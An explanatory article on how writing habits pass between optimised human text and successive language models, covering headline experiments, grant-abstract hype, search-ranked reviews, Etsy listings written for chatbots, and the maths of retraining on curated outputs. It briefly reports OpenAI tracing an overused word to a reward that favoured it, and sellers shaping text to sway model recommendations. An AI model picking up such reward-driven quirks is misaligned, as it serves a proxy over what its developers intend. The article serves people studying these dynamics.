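# Training on human writing already shaped by optimisation, and how the resulting feedback loop can be measured

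## How a model's habits can reach the models trained after it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from existing text. People wrote most of it, and much of it found readers because it did well on some measure, such as clicks, search ranking, citations or grants won. People now also publish a growing amount of AI-assisted text, meaning text that a model wrote or substantially edited, and developers train newer models on it along with the rest. A phrase that helped sell a course could therefore pass from advertisers to a model, return to the web in the model's writing, and end up in the next model. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback loop is and whether it explains any of the recognisable style of chatbots.

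### How a model acquires a style

A model learns from a body of text called the training corpus, which is mostly web pages but also includes books, academic papers and patent filings. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually followed slightly more likely next time. After a very large number of these adjustments, the result is a base model, which continues any text in the style of the corpus. For example, if it receives the first half of a sales page, it produces something like the second half.

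A base model makes a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on the web may be another question. Developers therefore train it further, usually on example answers first (supervised fine-tuning) and then through preference tuning. In preference tuning, human or machine judges compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the judges' marks, and then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its corpus, and preference tuning then shifts those frequencies toward what the judges like, so a slight preference for one kind of sentence can lead to a model that writes it constantly.

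Text is under optimisation pressure when a process keeps or rewards it based on a measured result. An editor who tries two headlines and keeps the one with more clicks applies such pressure, and so does a search engine. Style can change without anyone intending it if writers copy what worked. In *Rot, Rinse, Repeat*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Alexandra Frye describes how successful social media formats become courses and playbooks with rules for hooks and pacing. The result is a convention, a habit of wording, structure or tone that many texts share.

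A corpus can also be skewed for reasons other than optimisation. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* points out that models see almost nothing of unscripted conversation, which makes up most of human speech. It compares this to surviving Latin, a tenth of which was written by Cicero. That tenth contains 70% of the surviving uses of the Roman word for "republic", so anyone counting words in the surviving texts would overestimate how much Romans cared about the subject. This error could arise without any competition for readers. An unusual word frequency in a model's writing is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that optimisation pressure caused it.

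### One sentence pattern, four links

The "not X but Y" sentence is a good convention to track through the feedback loop because it is old, easy to count and notorious. The journalist Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, finds it in Shakespeare ("not in our stars, but in ourselves") and in a frozen-pizza commercial. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, traces it to a figure of self-correction that Cicero and Quintilian knew, and gives a modern example: "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

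The loop starts with human writers and the platforms that carry their work. If the pattern helps sell courses, the pages that use it survive and other copywriters imitate them. Boggia proposes this as one source of the models' habit, but says the pressure is plausible and unmeasured. Measuring it would require the pattern's selection advantage, meaning how much more likely readers or a ranking system are to pick a page with the pattern than the same page without it. It would also require the human rate before chatbots existed, which depends heavily on genre. Boggia counts 1.2 cases per 10,000 words in encyclopedic prose, 8.2 in informal answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and 17.2 in argumentative essays, though the essay figure comes from a single book, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A corpus with more essays would contain more of the pattern even if selection by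 readers or ranking systems played no part.

At the second link, a model learns the pattern. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that an idealised learner recovers the next-word probabilities of the published text, or the closest match it can represent, by minimising prediction error. Pretraining alone should therefore reproduce the pattern at about the rate found in the corpus. Researchers can measure this link by dividing the model's rate by the corpus rate within one genre, first for the base model and then after each later stage of training.

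Outside researchers cannot compute this ratio for commercial models, whose training corpora are secret, so they use a sample of human writing in place of the corpus. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that five commercial models use the Mandarin version of the pattern 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference, although the human writers were answering different questions. In English, the excess seems to depend on the genre. Boggia measured 33.5 cases per 10,000 words in speeches by Claude models, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers, the models' rate was only 1.3, compared with 8.2 for humans. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven comparisons Boggia made.

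At the third link, people publish what the model wrote. Two quantities matter here: prevalence, the true share of published documents that contain AI-assisted text, and the share of the model's patterns that survives human editing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares research papers on language processing from 2019 with papers from 2026. "Not X but Y" rose only from 0.097 to 0.126 uses per 1,000 words, while "rather than", a close relative, rose sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993. A study can therefore find a large or a small increase depending on its choice of marker, the countable feature used to represent a convention.

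Editing did little to remove the habit. Where a paper had several public versions, the rate of "rather than" was slightly higher in the latest than in the first. Zamaraeva and colleagues had drafted parts of their own paper with Claude, and removed ten instances of "rather than" by hand.

In the fourth link, this text enters the next training corpus. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry crawl that flagged some AI-assisted text in 74.2% of new English pages. The share in a training corpus may differ, because developers remove duplicates, filter out pages they judge poor and give some sources more weight than others. Measuring this link would therefore require finding the share of AI-assisted text in the corpus after that sorting, and then how much a given rise of the pattern in the corpus raises its rate in the new model.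 The new model may well belong to a different company from the one whose model wrote the text. One pass through the four links is called a round.

The strength of the loop is roughly the product of the strengths of these steps. If editors removed nine tenths of a model's excess uses of a pattern, the effect on the next model would shrink about tenfold, however popular the chatbot was. The loop can therefore be weak even when there is strong evidence for one of its steps.

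### Funnels, loops and a shortcut through people

Optimised human writing can shape a model without a feedback loop. Frye calls this an "optimization funnel" and gives the example of "brain rot", a social-media style of short repetitive phrases, instant emotion and claims that sound settled. Platforms promote the style and models may absorb it from their training data, but in her account it does not yet reinforce itself through training. It would if creators used models to produce such material cheaply and in bulk, until it filled a large share of later training data. Frye thinks a loop has already begun to form with the word "delve", which ChatGPT overused and people then picked up, so it returns to training data in their writing.

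In a funnel, each new model depends on what people are writing at the time, so models should drop a convention once readers stop rewarding it. In a closed loop, the convention can persist after that, because text from older models keeps adding it to the training data. Keeping AI-assisted text out of the corpus would break the loop but would not affect the funnel.

"Delve" is a weaker example than Frye acknowledges. In an earlier essay, *Do You “Delve”?* (Blog of the APA, 2025), she attributes the models' distinctive style to search-optimised prose that freelancers produced in bulk for content farms. A reader objected in the comments that the supposed signs of AI writing are just features of academic prose. Frye replied that empirical evidence favours her explanation, but cited none. Boggia reports that the researchers Tom Juzek and Zina Ward looked for the source of such words and found no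 evidence that the raw training data were responsible.

A feedback loop can run inside a single company, without optimised human text or the web. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one example. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The words then spread to answers written without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples containing them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used them more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy setting. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the recycled answers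 added to the reward's effect, so the case shows that a closed loop can exist but not how strong this one was.

A model's habits can also spread through people, even if developers stop training new models. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day may start to say "delve" unprompted. In a study described by the Blog of the APA, Yakura and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and YouTube videos and found that words typical of chatbots became more common in speech after ChatGPT's release. Juzek warned in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show", and some of these words may already have been growing more common.

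This route complicates measurement. A person who has picked up the habit and writes it unaided produces human text, so a filter with even a perfect detector of AI writing would admit it to the next corpus. Counts of a marker in published writing, such as research papers, include text from both routes.

### What could happen over many rounds

Drift is change from round to round caused by chance in sampling. According to Riis, a word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* generated words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. A word that occurs once in 100,000 therefore has a 37% chance of vanishing from a batch of 100,000 words, while a common word is very unlikely to vanish. Selection is change that occurs because some texts are published, ranked or kept more often than others. Drift doesn't change a form's expected frequency, so a steady rise in a pattern as common as "not X but Y" needs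 another explanation.

Model collapse is the loss of rare forms, and then of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Style can change without collapse. Liu and Han retrained eight small models on a shared pool of their own text for five rounds. Common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, yet no model began to repeat itself.

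A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the dispute over whether the loop amplifies a model's habits. Suppose a model writes "not X but Y" at three times the human rate, which is about what the detection company Pangram, quoted by Oremus, estimates for the variant "not just X but Y". Suppose unedited model text makes up a fifth of each new corpus. The pattern's rate in the next corpus is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times the human rate. If every model triples the rate in its corpus, the next model writes the pattern at 4.2 times the human rate, the one after at 4.9, and the series levels off at 6. If two fifths of each corpus comes from models, the same rule gives 5.4, then 8.3, and the rate keeps rising until the pattern crowds out other sentences. But if preference tuning fixes the rate at three times the human rate whatever the corpus contains, the next model also writes the pattern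 at that rate, and the loop does not increase it.

One view of the feedback loop is that selection amplifies writing conventions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) proves a similar result for models that train on outputs people have picked. With each round of training, the models move toward what those people prefer.

On the second view, text independent of the model limits the conventions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls the part of the data that does not depend on the model in use a stable signal. Hardt writes β for the feedback strength, the share of a change in one model that reappears in the next through the data. In the invented example β is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and any value between zero and one makes the series settle. Hardt proves that suitable restraints on each training step can make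 retraining converge even when β is larger. But a series can settle at a high level, which in the example is six times the human rate. The human four fifths of the corpus is also a stable signal only as long as people do not pick up the habit themselves.

The third view is that the habits come mainly from preference tuning. Juzek and Ward (2025) investigate this for overused words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. If this view is right, a developer could clean the corpus thoroughly and still get a model that often writes "not X but Y", because the judges keep rewarding it.

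The views differ most clearly in what they imply for base models. If the loop runs through the corpus, later base models should use the pattern more than earlier ones, even before any judge has seen an answer. If tuning is responsible, base models should stay near the human rate, and the excess should appear only after tuning and rise or fall whenever a company changes its judges or rewards. Amplification and restraint would look the same for the first few rounds. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the increases are shrinking, which depends on how much of the corpus is still unaffected by model output.

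## What competition for readers, funding and search rank did to human writing

Competition can affect a model through its training data only if it changed what people wrote. Experiments can show that readers prefer a certain wording, and counts over time can show that the wording became more common. Researchers have both kinds of evidence for news headlines, but mainly trends and correlations for scientific writing, search results and online shops, which leave more room for other causes.

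### News headlines

Newspaper headlines used to be terse, as in The Guardian's "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt". Around 2013, the website Upworthy became famous for long, chatty headlines that held back the point of a story so that people would click to find out, such as one ending "That Backfired For Her."

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) examined how far ordinary news had moved toward this style by counting features of about 40 million English-language headlines. Some 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia over two decades. The other 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010. The study compared these with Upworthy's headlines and 2.3 million titles of scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review.

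News headlines got longer by about a quarter of a word a year. More of them contained a verb, a pronoun or a word such as "why" or "what", and more were negative. Headlines without a full sentence, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", made up roughly half of New York Times headlines in 2000, and their share then declined. On many measures, news headlines became less like the preprint titles and more like Upworthy's headlines. The trends were similar in outlets of higher and lower quality, in outlets with different politics, and across the sections of The New York Times, so a growing share of tabloids or a new mix of topics is unlikely to explain them.

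Nickl and colleagues see this trend as cultural selection. A journalist may learn from tests which headlines do well, or may just imitate the most visible headlines, which are often the ones that already won readers. Random drift could also make a form more common, but it is unlikely to have raised so many click-related features together just as newspapers moved online. The only predictor in their statistical analysis is the year of publication, and much else changed over those years, so the study documents a trend without identifying its cause.

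Upworthy's experiments give better evidence of causation. The site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many people clicked on each. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these trials, covering about 105,000 variants and more than 370 million views. Excluding trials that tested only one headline left 12,448. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, a negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 views.

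The effect of a single word remains somewhat uncertain because Upworthy randomised whole headlines, which usually differed in many words at once. Researchers must therefore separate out the effect of negative words statistically. Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a girl and some cartoons, each with a negative word ("crushed", "ugly", "heartbreaking" or "troubling"). Their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%, a far larger relative difference than the 2.3% effect estimated for a negative word.

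In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which headline won in each of 24,333 pairs from the same archive. They used the headlines' length, readability, pronouns, articles and emotional words, and were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer headlines and those with negative words were more likely to win, as were those with "I", "she" or "they", but "we" made a win less likely. Unlike Robertson and colleagues, the study found no reliable effect of positive words.

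Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of its tests may not have been properly randomised, probably because a server showed all visitors the same headline for a time before switching to the next. The two teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

A 2.3% advantage is small, but it could change a genre if it compounded. If writers copied headlines exactly in proportion to their clicks, the odds that a headline contained a negative word would double after about 30 cycles of copying. Newsrooms don't copy this mechanically, but they do publish every day. People also share negative articles more often, as *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found.

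Several other things could explain the change in headlines. Two-sentence headlines may not have fitted in the limited space of a printed page. Publishing online is also cheap, which may be why articles in The New York Times grew longer along with their headlines, even though one might expect competition for attention to shorten them. Written language may also have become more informal. Writers' own tastes may matter too. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, although this did not bring more clicks.

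Competition doesn't always make text longer. The titles of English novels became shorter in the 18th and 19th centuries as more novels were published. Nickl and colleagues suggest that readers had to remember a book's title to recommend it, whereas an online headline only has to hold attention for a moment. That may be right, but it means competition can explain a change in either direction, so growing length is poor evidence of competition.

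Negativity is better evidence of competition's effect than headline length. Nickl and colleagues found that tone did not depend on length, so extra space can't explain why headlines became more negative. The Upworthy trials also show that readers click more often on negative wording. The main remaining alternative explanation is that the news itself got worse, which counting headlines cannot rule out.

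### Scientific abstracts and grant applications

While news headlines became more negative, the preprint titles that Nickl and colleagues used for comparison became more positive. This makes it hard to explain both trends by one general change in taste. Scientists also compete, but for the approval of journal editors and grant reviewers rather than people scrolling through a news feed.

*Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015) tracks 25 positive words, such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented", in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The share of records with at least one of these words in the title or abstract rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. Negative words rose less, from 1.3% to 3.2%, and neutral words such as "blood" and "kidney" did not rise. In published books, use of the positive words grew by only 46%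 between 1975 and 2009. Vinkers and colleagues suspect that scientists exaggerate to get published, but they did not test this, and they acknowledge that improvements in science may justify some of the praise.

Part of the nearly ninefold increase in positive words comes from the way it was measured. *Positivity?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that only 40.4% of the 1975 records had an abstract, compared with 85.8% in 2014, and that abstracts also got longer. A longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Per million words, uses of the 25 positive words rose only about fourfold, from 292 to 1,152. Some of those uses weren't praise, since "bright" often described light and "supportive" often described medical care. The word "we" rose even more, from 685 to 3,886 per million, probably because scientists began writing "we measured" where they had once used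 the passive. Large changes in word frequency are evidently common in this literature, and many have nothing to do with self-promotion.

The computer scientist Peter Dodds also objected, in BioEd Online's *‘Novel amazing innovative’ positive words on the rise in science papers*, that scientists may once have used other, equally positive words that have since gone out of fashion. A list of words chosen in advance would then count the new words but miss the old ones.

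Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, avoided most of these problems. They studied 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. They looked for every adjective whose frequency differed between the first and last years, rather than choosing words in advance. Two of the researchers then read example sentences and labelled an adjective "hype" if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. They counted a use as promotional if a writer could delete the adjective or replace it with a more neutral word without losing information.

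The researchers identified 139 promotional adjectives in applicants' abstracts, and 130 of them had become more common. "Novel" grew the most, followed by "critical" and "key". Together the 130 adjectives gained 7,690 uses per million words, while the nine that declined, including "important" and "major", lost only 686. New praise replacing old therefore explains less than a tenth of the increase, at least among these words. The researchers judged adjectives by how applicants used them in 2020, so they could have missed praise that had fallen out of use by then. The share of abstracts with at least one of the 139 adjectives rose from 72% to 97%. Adjectives as a whole did not become more common, so the promotional ones replaced plainer ones.

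Journal papers changed in a similar but less uniform way. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* (Halvorson, Wong and Feeley, 2024) applied the same list to 112,916 abstracts. The share containing at least one of the adjectives rose from 67.0% in 1985 to 92.5% in 2020, but 40 of the 139 adjectives became less common.

It is harder to show that reviewers rewarded this language. The NIH asks reviewers to score a proposal's significance and innovation, among other things, which gives applicants a reason to call their work significant and innovative. But Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications to compare with the funded ones. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* makes that comparison for several funders, including the NIH, and finds more promotional words in the funded applications. In *Use of Promotional Language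 in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) report that the odds of success can be more than 50% higher for applications with the most promotional wording than for those with the least.

Both results are correlations. Qiu and colleagues found that the applicant's age and gender and the size of the grant explained most of the variation in promotional language, and any of these might affect funding in other ways. Some applicants may also call their work novel because it is novel. A convincing test would, like Upworthy's, compare versions of the same text, with reviewers scoring a proposal either with or without its promotional adjectives.

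### Product reviews that rank well in search

Many product review websites earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. These affiliate links earn little if few people find the page, so the owners have a strong incentive to write whatever search engines rank highly.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) used product reviews to test search quality. They ran 7,392 queries, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", on Google (through Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo, and saved the top 20 results repeatedly between August 2022 and September 2023. On average, pages nearer the top were longer, easier to read and more repetitive, and had more affiliate links and more headings relative to their length.

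The correlations between rank and these features were very strong, often above 0.9 in size, but Bevendorff and colleagues calculated them from averages over all the pages at each rank. Individual pages varied so much that no feature could predict where a particular page would appear. The correlations also don't establish that search engines reward these features. Site owners may add affiliate links once a page ranks well, and a well-known magazine may rank highly because of its reputation while also earning commissions. Magazines made up 31% of the sites that appeared most often in Google's results.

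In searches for product reviews, 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's contained affiliate links. The share was 18% on ChatNoir, a research search engine that mostly matches words and so gives site owners less to exploit. In a large collection of popular web pages, it was only 2.35%. Most of the gap between 2.35% and 18% is probably due to the queries being for product reviews. Optimisation for search could explain the further rise to 29% or 42%, although ChatNoir also searches a smaller collection of pages. Developers collect pages for training whether or not they rank well, so the 2.35% figure is probably closer to what a model learns from, and optimised product reviews may be a small part of a corpus even where they dominate search results.

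Site owners also had to write for a ranking system that Google changed several times during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results after an update, but affiliate pages slowly became more common again between updates. Vocabulary became more repetitive over the year on all the search engines. Some of the later text may not be human writing, because ChatGPT appeared three months after the first collection and people could have used it to produce reviews in bulk.

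### Shop listings for AI readers

Sellers now have a reason to write for AI models as well as people, because chatbots recommend products. Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, was the first platform whose products people could buy inside ChatGPT. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) examined more than six million Etsy listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to find out whether the text of a listing had come to have more influence on a model's choice of products.

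They first had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini make a selection decision about each listing. They then trained a smaller model to predict that decision from the listing's text, and trained another copy to predict it without the text. The information that the text provides is

log₂(probability of the actual decision with the text) − log₂(probability without it),

measured in bits. For example, if the text raises the predicted probability of the correct answer from 50% to 80%, it provides log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. After ChatGPT's release the average rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. In a separate study with people, the listings had become slightly less informative to human readers, if they had changed at all.

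The increase came in two waves, one after ChatGPT's release and another in late 2024, when ChatGPT Search began to read live listings. The effect weakened in between, and *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth, suggests that sellers had realised chatbots were relying on old training data. There was no significant increase for art or books, where buyers may object to AI. Frey and Ethayarajh report that AI-assisted writing cannot explain the result.

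The study is observational, and nobody recorded why sellers changed their listings. They may have optimised for chatbots on purpose, copied successful competitors, or used a chatbot as a stand-in for a human buyer. The earlier wave is especially hard to explain as deliberate, because ChatGPT could not yet read the listings. More information doesn't mean more sales, since the information can make it easier to predict that a model will reject the product. Listings with more of this information did have more customer reviews, a rough measure of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

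If sellers are adapting to chatbots, a text may fall outside Hardt's stable signal even if a human wrote it. Sellers could write a listing themselves and still choose the words because of how ChatGPT responds to them.

### Which of these habits resemble AI style

The promotional adjectives from grant applications are the closest to what people now call AI style. "Crucial", "pivotal", "comprehensive", "robust", "seamless", "vibrant" and "transformative" are all familiar from chatbot prose, and all are on the list that Millar and colleagues drew from abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The many headings in the product reviews are familiar too, since chatbots often use them to break up long answers.

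Headline writing resembles AI style much less. Chatbots usually state the point of an answer instead of hiding it, and they tend to sound upbeat, whereas Upworthy's readers clicked more on negative headlines. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models simply copy whatever attracted the most clicks, because headlines are a tiny part of most web pages and preference tuning could remove their tone. Writing for AI readers doesn't necessarily sound like AI either. According to Chicago Booth, the words that made a model's decisions about Etsy listings more predictable included "junk", "scarce" and "oddities", while "cheery", "radiance" and "sincere" made them less predictable.

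None of these studies counted uses of "not X but Y", so they don't show whether competition made the pattern more common. Researchers could look for headlines with the pattern in the Upworthy archive and compare their clicks with those of other headlines for the same story. Boggia's explanation lacks an estimate of the pattern's selection advantage, and this comparison would provide a first one, though only for one website and one kind of text.

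Similar wording is weak evidence that models learned a habit from optimised text, and experiments that train models on popular posts test this more directly. Promotional adjectives were becoming more common long before chatbots, so researchers measuring AI's influence on human writing should compare current use with the rate the older trend would have reached without chatbots. If they only compare the use of "novel" or "crucial" in papers from 2020 and 2025, they could credit chatbots with growth that began decades earlier. This matters less for a sudden jump, such as the rise of "delve" after 2022, than for words that were already becoming more common every year.

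## The case that repeated training on selected text amplifies what selection rewards

Human writers spread a successful headline style slowly, because each has to notice what works and copy it. A language model could speed this up. If people publish the outputs they like best and a developer trains the next model on them, that model will use the preferred style more often. People then choose among its outputs in the same way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, by Damien Ferbach and colleagues, proves that under idealised conditions this continues until the model produces only the kind of output people like most.

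### How choosing an output trains the next model

The paper's main real-world example is JourneyDB, a dataset of pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney answers a request with four pictures, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB includes only enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it is training on users' choices, even though the dataset leaves out the pictures they passed over. Someone who asks a chatbot for several headlines and publishes one of them makes the same kind of choice.

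Ferbach and colleagues describe each round in three steps. First, the model produces K candidates. A person then publishes one, choosing candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much people like it. The next model learns to produce each kind of output as often as people published it.

e^r(x) is a selection weight. When two texts are compared and one has twice the weight of the other, it is chosen two thirds of the time. A search engine that shows one page twice as often as another has the same effect on the corpus as readers who prefer the first page two to one, so the weight need not come from readers' taste.

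When K is large, the three steps reduce to one formula. If p(x) is the probability that the current model produces x, then

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r over the model's outputs).

Dividing by the average weight makes the probabilities add up to one. A text then becomes more common if its weight is above the current average and rarer if it is below. Since the average rises as texts with higher weights spread, a text that became more common in early rounds can become rarer later.

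Here the amplification comes entirely from people's choices. The model reproduces a convention at the same rate as its corpus, but the convention still becomes more common because what people publish differs from what the model wrote. In the earlier invented calculation for "not X but Y", the model itself tripled the rate in its corpus.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of a model's texts are hooked, meaning they delay the point to keep people reading, and that hooked texts have a selection weight of 2 while plain ones have a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If K is large, the hooked share in the next model is 0.1 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. Each round doubles the odds of hooked to plain text, so after five rounds they have risen from 1:9 to 32:9, a hooked share of about 78%.

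| Round | Only selected text, large K | Only selected text, K = 2 | Half original human text, large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 47% | 21% | 20% |
| 4 | 64% | 27% | 22% |
| 5 | 78% | 34% | 23% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Growth is slower when people choose between only two candidates, because 81% of pairs contain no hooked text. Another 18% contain one text of each style, and people choose the hooked one two thirds of the time, so these pairs supply 12 percentage points of the hooked share of chosen texts. Both texts are hooked in the remaining 1% of pairs, which brings the share to 13%. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, it would reach 15% after the first step.

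*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests how many candidates (K) are needed for the large-K formula to apply. In its simulations, results were nearly the same for every K from 256 upward, but the preferred outputs spread more slowly with 16 or 32 candidates. Someone choosing between a few drafts has far fewer than 256 candidates, though a search engine that ranks thousands of pages may have more.

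The last column of the table assumes that half of each corpus is always the original human text, in which 10% is hooked. The hooked share then settles at 25%, so the convention becomes two and a half times as common without taking over. At that point, selection raises the share to 40% in the selected half, and averaging that with the 10% in the human half gives 25% again. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that such a mixture converges when K is very large, and its formula for the limit also gives 25%.

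A selection weight of 2 is probably high for a single feature of style. In the Upworthy trials, an extra negative word raised a headline's click rate by 2.3%. With a weight of 1.023, five rounds would raise a style's share from 10% to only 11%, even with a large K and no original text in the corpus. Several stages of selection could have a larger effect, because their weights multiply. If writers choosing drafts, platforms ranking pages and developers filtering a corpus each favoured hooked text by 26%, the combined weight would be about 2. Nobody has measured these stages together for any convention.

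### Preference tuning that nobody set up

Repeated selection has the same mathematical effect as a form of preference tuning. In RLHF, a developer not only rewards a model for answers that judges like but also penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the model could end up giving only the few answers that the reward model scores highest. If p₀ is the starting model and b is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is a model that produces x with a probability proportional to

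p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/b).

In the selection loop with large K, each round multiplies the probability of x by e^r(x) and then rescales. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)). RLHF gives the same distribution when its penalty strength b is 1/t, so five rounds of publishing and retraining have the same effect as RLHF with b = 1/5.

Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because imitating selected examples seems a different task from maximising a reward. RLHF also uses comparisons that include the losing answers, while the loop requires only the winners. The developer may believe the model is simply learning to imitate good examples from the web, even though people's preferences enter through the choice of examples.

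RLHF also differs from the loop in that a developer sets the penalty and can raise it if the model's writing becomes monotonous. In the loop, the equivalent penalty weakens with every round, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, without anyone choosing to weaken it.

This makes it hard to infer the cause of a chatbot's style from its answers. If web readers and paid judges liked the same things, five rounds of selection and one session of tuning could produce identical models. A researcher could tell them apart only by their training history, including whether the style was present before preference tuning.

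### Why the average rises and variety disappears

In each round, the average selection weight rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r) ÷ (highest possible e^r).

The variance measures how much the weights of the model's outputs differ. If all the outputs have the same weight, selecting among them changes nothing, and the more the weights differ, the more selection can raise the average. In the worked example with large K, the average weight starts at 1.10 and the variance is 0.09. The exact gain is the variance divided by the average, about 0.08, which raises the average to 1.18.

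The variance must eventually shrink toward zero. The average cannot exceed the highest possible weight, so the total of all the gains is limited, and each gain is at least a fixed multiple of the variance. In the example, the variance first grows as hooked and plain texts approach equal numbers, then falls as plain texts disappear. Someone who watched only the first few rounds could conclude that the model's writing was becoming more varied.

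Some variety remains. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest weight, but in the same proportions to one another as at the start. If selection rewarded hooks regardless of topic, the ratio of football texts to gardening texts among those with hooks would not change. The theory also implies that selection can spread styles the first model produced but cannot create new ones.

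A convention can spread in this process even if nobody prefers it. Suppose "not X but Y" appears in 40% of hooked texts and 10% of plain ones, but has no effect on what people choose. It starts out in 13% of all texts, rises to 33% after five rounds with large K and no original text, and approaches 40% with further rounds. An experiment showing that readers are indifferent to the pattern would therefore not rule out selection as the reason it spread, because readers may have been selecting something that tends to accompany it.

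### What the experiments tested

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data and small photographs, not on prose. In one test, a model learned to generate points in eight clusters, and points near the centre of one cluster were more likely to be selected. After repeated training on the selected points alone, the model generated only points in that cluster.

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as airplanes and ships. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and an automatic rule chose 2,500 of them for further training. When the rule favoured images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, airplanes dominated the model's output within ten rounds.

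Another CIFAR-10 test showed that selection can have side effects. The rule favoured images that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever their class. Because the classifier identifies some classes more easily than others, the easier classes gradually became more common. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and average confidence rose for a time and then levelled off.

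In a later experiment with text, Falahati and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, through 30 rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 500 responses and trained on the ones that automatic scorers chose. Selecting only for helpfulness made the responses more helpful but less safe, while selecting only for safety did the reverse. Alternating between the two criteria kept both scores competitive.

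Selection by one criterion also produced more repetitive wording than selection by both. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, was 0.47 to 0.49 with one criterion and about 0.60 with both. None of the three versions trained on randomly chosen responses, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of training on the model's own text.

The experiments support the basic mechanism, since selection pushed models toward whatever it rewarded, including in text. But automatic scorers made all the choices, and neither team counted a writing convention such as hooks or "not X but Y". For a closer test, researchers could ask people to choose drafts for publication, then train one model on those drafts and another on randomly chosen ones. They could count conventions in both models' output over several rounds of selection and training.

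### Readers who disagree or change their minds

The basic theory assumes that everyone assigns the same r(x) and that r(x) never changes. Zhao and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting choices vary randomly and raters differ. When K is large, the result changes little because the loop follows the average weight across raters. Hooks can still take over if some people prefer them more strongly than others prefer plain text.

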